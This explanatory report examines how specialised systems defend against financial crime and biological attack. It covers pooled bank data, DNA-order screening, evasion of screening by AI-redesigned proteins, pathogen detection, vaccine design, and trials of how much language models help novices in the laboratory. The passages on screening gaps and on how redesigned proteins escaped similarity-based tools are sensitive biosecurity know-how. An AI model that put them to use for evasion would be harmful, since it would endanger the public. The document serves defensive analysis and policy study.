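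The payment system's score helped much less in Hertha than pooled data did in Aurora. Hertha's banks started with richer information, and some of its schemes used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash, which the payment system couldn't see. Sharing helped most with schemes spread across many banks, and for some of these it doubled accuracy. The banks also had to learn when to trust the payment system's score. Feeding it into their own models worked better than taking the higher of that score and their own.

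Hertha also tested whether a more advanced model would help, using average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises performance across different numbers of flagged accounts. On new scheme types, adding the payment system's score to the banks' models raised average precision from 0.12 to 0.15. Replacing boosted trees with a deep learning model raised it again to 0.24, so model ability mattered more here than sharing the score.

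That gain still depended on labels. When the researchers used a model that looked for unusual accounts without labels, the payment system found only 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% with labels. Even on the new scheme types, the model trained on labelled examples of other schemes found 31%, while the one without labels found 5%. The unlabelled model was of a different and simpler type, so a stronger one might do better, but it would still need some way to tell which unusual accounts were criminal, since most are legitimate.

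### The costs of sharing

The case for banks sharing payment data is strong where criminals spread a scheme across several banks. But a complete pool of this data would show where people shop, whom they support and which doctors they pay, and anyone who broke into it could learn all of this at once.

Aurora tested ways to let institutions analyse pooled data without revealing it. It first tried *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but the encrypted records were too large to process. It then encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the rest. It also tried *federated learning*, in which each institution trains the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model.

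| Arrangement | Launderers found |
|---|---|
| Protected data pooled across borders | about 75% |
| Protected data pooled in each country, with federated learning between countries | about 70% |
| Protected data pooled in each country only | about 60% |
| Federated learning only, with no pooling | slightly under 70% |

Federated learning alone found nearly as many launderers as the second arrangement. But it reduced false positives by only 40% compared with fixed rules at single institutions, while cross-border pooling reduced them by up to 80%. It also often missed links between launderers at different institutions.

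None of these techniques removes the legal problem. Encrypted records may still count as personal data, because somebody with the key can connect them to a person. An attacker might also reconstruct some of the original data from a federated model's updates. Anthony objects to the existing reports on constitutional grounds, arguing that American investigators should need a warrant for people's financial records. A larger shared system would probably strengthen that objection.

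Mistakes would also spread further. In a country with 50 million accounts, a detector that flagged 1% of them with Hertha's best precision would wrongly flag about 255,000. If every bank received the same warning, some of their holders might have trouble getting an account anywhere.

Hertha's arrangement is less intrusive than a full pool, because the payment system uses data it already has and sends the banks only risk scores and related details. Its operator would still need the banks to report what they found about each flagged account, and those findings would again be the banks' own judgements. The project also suggests getting intelligence from law enforcement, which could supply some labels based on confirmed crimes. But police may not want to reveal whom they are investigating, and a bank that suddenly closed an account could warn the suspect.

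Simulations can't establish how much real banks would gain. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* web page, a second phase aimed at running real-world trials began in July 2025, but the page gives no results.

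## Do specialised systems protect biology against a general attacker?

A supplier that ships the DNA of a pandemic virus to the wrong person may get no second chance, whereas a bank that misses a money launderer can improve its detector. The tolerated number of successful attacks, $s$, is therefore a small fraction of one a year. If there were ten serious attempts a year and people would accept one success in a thousand years, each attempt could have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding. No single system comes close to that, so defenders use several that act at different stages.

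| Defence | What it takes in | What it gives out | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | A sequence and the customer's details | A decision to make, refuse or investigate the order | Before the attacker has the material |
| Pathogen detection | Genetic material from patients or sewage | A list of organisms, or a warning that something unknown is spreading | After a release |
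| Design of vaccines and treatments | The pathogen's genome or the shape of its proteins | Candidate molecules to make and test | After detection |

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who need a gene usually order it from a company that makes DNA to specification from *nucleotides*, its chemical letters. In 2002, when scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, each nucleotide cost more than \$10. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

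DNA suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that they compare both the DNA and the protein it would produce, and check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Most screening software is about as narrow as a specialist defender can be, because it only measures how closely a sequence resembles one in a database.

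When a match is unclear, a human expert has to decide. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. False alarms account for much of the expense because real attacks are rare. If suppliers received ten million orders a year, one of them malicious, and the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, staff would investigate about 10,000 legitimate orders for each malicious one. At a hypothetical \$100 per check, that would cost \$1 million a year.

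Baum and colleagues built a free system, SecureDNA, that needs no human reviewer. It looks for exact matches to short stretches of DNA or protein that occur only in controlled organisms, or in variants that software predicts would still work. Encryption hides both the customer's design and the list of controlled sequences, so an attacker can't download the list and study it. The system screens pieces as short as 30 nucleotides. Its developers ran it on 67 million nucleotides of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, and report that it very rarely flagged harmless sequences. This supports their claim about false alarms, but ordinary orders contain almost no attacks, so the test can't show how many attacks the system would catch.

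### Who has to screen

Most suppliers that screen do so voluntarily. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, monitor an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

The United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for stricter screening. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that an approved screener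 has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories and companies that take no federal money are exempt. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also pointed out that the rules apply only to newly sold machines, and that Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of SecureDNA's developers, welcomed the policy but objected that it exempts pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. SecureDNA already screens shorter pieces. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would require suppliers to screen orders whoever their customers are, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology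 Security Framework*.

American law can't reach every supplier. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that one poorly regulated supplier can undo the work of all the others. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

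A rough calculation shows why coverage matters so much. If companies with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 97% of dangerous ones, an attacker who chose a supplier at random, weighted by market share, would succeed about 22% of the time. Software that caught 99% would reduce this only to about 21%, whereas raising coverage to 95% of the market would reduce it to about 8%.

Those figures assume that the attacker can't tell which suppliers screen. If the attacker can tell, the chance is close to 100% until every supplier takes part. For this reason, one of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's proposed targets for 2030 is to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through. The other targets, listed in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders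 and customers, for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for legitimate customers to still get DNA cheaply and easily. Even if the industry met the testing target, one supplier in ten would still fail the tests.

### AI-redesigned proteins

Screening by resemblance has a weakness if AI can change a protein's sequence without changing its function. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this weakness was in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used freely available design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening tools. The tools missed thousands, and some did much worse than others.

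The team, which included makers of screening software and two DNA suppliers, then repaired the tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports an average detection rate of 97% after the repairs, counting only the versions that computer models judged most likely to work like the originals.

Nobody made these proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the undetected ones would have been dangerous. Many of the 3% may do nothing, but some versions that the models dismissed may work, and the 97% leaves these out. In a separate study, researchers made redesigned versions of harmless proteins. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the results suggest that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the repaired software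 and still keep it working. That is reassuring, although dangerous proteins may tolerate changes differently from harmless ones.

The 2026 paper also tested whether the software recognises short pieces of redesigned proteins, because an attacker might order pieces instead of a whole gene. Two of the four tools did this well without further changes. Another missed many dangerous pieces, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but alternative versions of both did better. The researchers scored the tools with *Matthews correlation*, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for guessing. At 50 nucleotides, the length at which the new American policy starts to require screening, the scores ran from about 0.5 to 0.8, so the choice of tool matters a lot to a supplier. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, a tool that got 75% of each right would score 0.5, and one that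 got 90% right would score 0.8.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the tools work. The researchers included a redesigned protein only if at least three of the four original tools had flagged the whole sequence, which left out most of the hardest cases. The Go experiments also suggest caution about any repair that its makers have tested mainly on known attacks. NIST plans to attack approved screening software, and independent testers who can adapt to each repair would provide much stronger evidence.

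### Detecting an unknown pathogen

If prevention fails, someone has to detect the outbreak. An ordinary laboratory test checks for one organism or a short list of them. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software identifies the organisms they came from. The University of California, San Francisco, used this method on 4,828 spinal fluid samples over seven years, and its doctors reported in 2024 that the test had found 63% of infections, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The university's similar test for respiratory viruses gives results in less than a day.

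Sewage testing covers far more people than hospital tests do, but almost none of the genetic material in sewage comes from any one virus. Software can look for unfamiliar sequences that become more common each week, as those of a spreading virus would. There are also specialist models for this kind of data, such as METAGENE-1, which was released in 2025. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.5 trillion letters of genetic sequence from sewage, which general language models have mostly not been trained on.

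Spending more on sequencing gives earlier warning, but each extra day costs more than the last. Suppose that when 1% of a city's people are infected, one fragment in ten million comes from the new virus, and the software needs ten of these fragments to raise an alarm. If the laboratory reads a billion fragments per sample, it can detect the virus once 0.1% of people are infected, or 1,000 in a city of a million. Reading ten billion would lower this to 100 people. If infections double every three days, the alarm would come about ten days earlier. At an assumed price of \$1,000 per billion fragments, this would raise the cost of each sample from \$1,000 to \$10,000.

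Ten days could matter a great deal, but only in a city that takes samples. The method also can't identify an attacker who has not yet released anything. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* suggests that designed proteins could reduce the cost by capturing a pathogen from a sample and concentrating it, so that a laboratory would need to read fewer fragments.

### Designing vaccines and treatments

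AI can design a candidate vaccine or treatment very quickly, but design took up little of the development time even before recent AI tools existed. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finalised its vaccine's sequence two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. Instant design would have saved less than 1% of that time. Animal tests, human trials and manufacturing took nearly all the rest, and the American government spent more than \$10 billion to speed them up.

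South Korea's Covid vaccine SKYCovione uses a protein particle, designed with software, that displays part of the virus to the immune system. Regulators approved it in June 2022, about 18 months after the first Covid vaccines. Newer design methods have produced proteins that stick to influenza and Covid viruses, and others that protected mice from snake toxins. These methods may improve treatments, but a protein that protects mice still has to go through human trials.

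The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. That is still slow compared with an uncontrolled outbreak. If infections doubled every three days, 100 days would allow 33 doublings, enough in principle to turn one infection into more than eight billion. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or avoid one another, but masks, isolation and hospital capacity still have to limit the damage until a vaccine arrives. AI could probably save more time before an outbreak than during one, by preparing and testing vaccine designs for whole families of viruses.

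### What general models give an attacker

Judged by test scores, general models now appear to be very good virologists. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) consists of practical questions about laboratory work, many with images. OpenAI's general model o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. In June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and many scientists asked the American government to make DNA screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes their warning that the lack of knowledge that has held back would-be attackers may "meaningfully erode".

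*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on harmless versions of the tasks involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

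The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The available models included o3, which had beaten experts on the written test, but they gave beginners no clear advantage on this outcome. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models often gave wrong answers when participants needed exact sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

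The trial does not rule out a substantial benefit, though. So few people finished that the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of roughly 40% with models and 19% without, and had chosen the number of participants accordingly. The more detailed results mostly favoured the models:

| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
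|---|---|---|
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

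The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. It is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026, and nobody has published a comparable trial with those. The trial was also easier in several ways than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

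Trained biologists may be a greater concern than beginners. They can ask better questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the advice, so the same model might help them much more. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

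These are a developer's own conclusions, and outsiders can rarely check them because much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the research group SecureBio was allowed to read the full chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report, and called this the first outside review of its kind. No randomised trial has measured how much current models help skilled people in a laboratory.

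### How biology differs from cyber security

A software agent can try thousands of attacks in an afternoon, and most failures have no consequences. Biological attacks are harder to repeat because cells take days to grow and materials run out. A failed attempt may also reveal the attacker. Under the new American policy, approved screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which makes repeated attempts much riskier than sending another fraudulent email.

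Because an attacker must succeed at several stages, even imperfect defences can considerably reduce the overall chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a beginner has a 3% chance of getting an order past screening and a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work. If the two are independent, the combined chance is 0.15%, which is still 15 times the limit of one in 10,000 from the start of this section. A skilled group facing the same screening, but with a 50% chance in the laboratory, would succeed 1.5% of the time. If the beginner finds a supplier that does not screen, the chance returns to 5%, however good the software is at other suppliers.

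Laboratory automation could remove some of this protection. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once models can use tools that run laboratory procedures. Such tools would most help a general agent that plans well but cannot physically carry out experiments, so companies that offer automated experiments may need to screen customers and their requests much as DNA suppliers do.

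The defender also faces physical delays. A software company can sometimes release a patch within a day and install it on millions of machines by the next. A vaccine must be safe as well as effective, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Defence against a pathogen that spreads easily therefore has to rely mostly on prevention, which makes gaps in screening especially serious.

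Attackers and defenders can both use specialised biological models. Like the protein-structure programs that once far outperformed general models, these learn from data other than ordinary text, and a general agent can run them as tools. Software that designs new treatments can also redesign a toxin. But attackers have the harder design problem because their protein must both escape screening and work, while defenders only need to recognise it. Defenders can also use the attackers' tools to make examples for testing their own software, and they can keep those examples private, as Wittmann and colleagues did with the detailed results of their 2026 study.

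This advantage would shrink if design tools learned to make working proteins that look nothing like natural ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that screening software should predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Nobody has such a system ready for use. Even a very good one might fail on short pieces of DNA, which may contain too little information to reveal their function. Suppliers would then have to judge those orders by who the customer was and what else they had bought.
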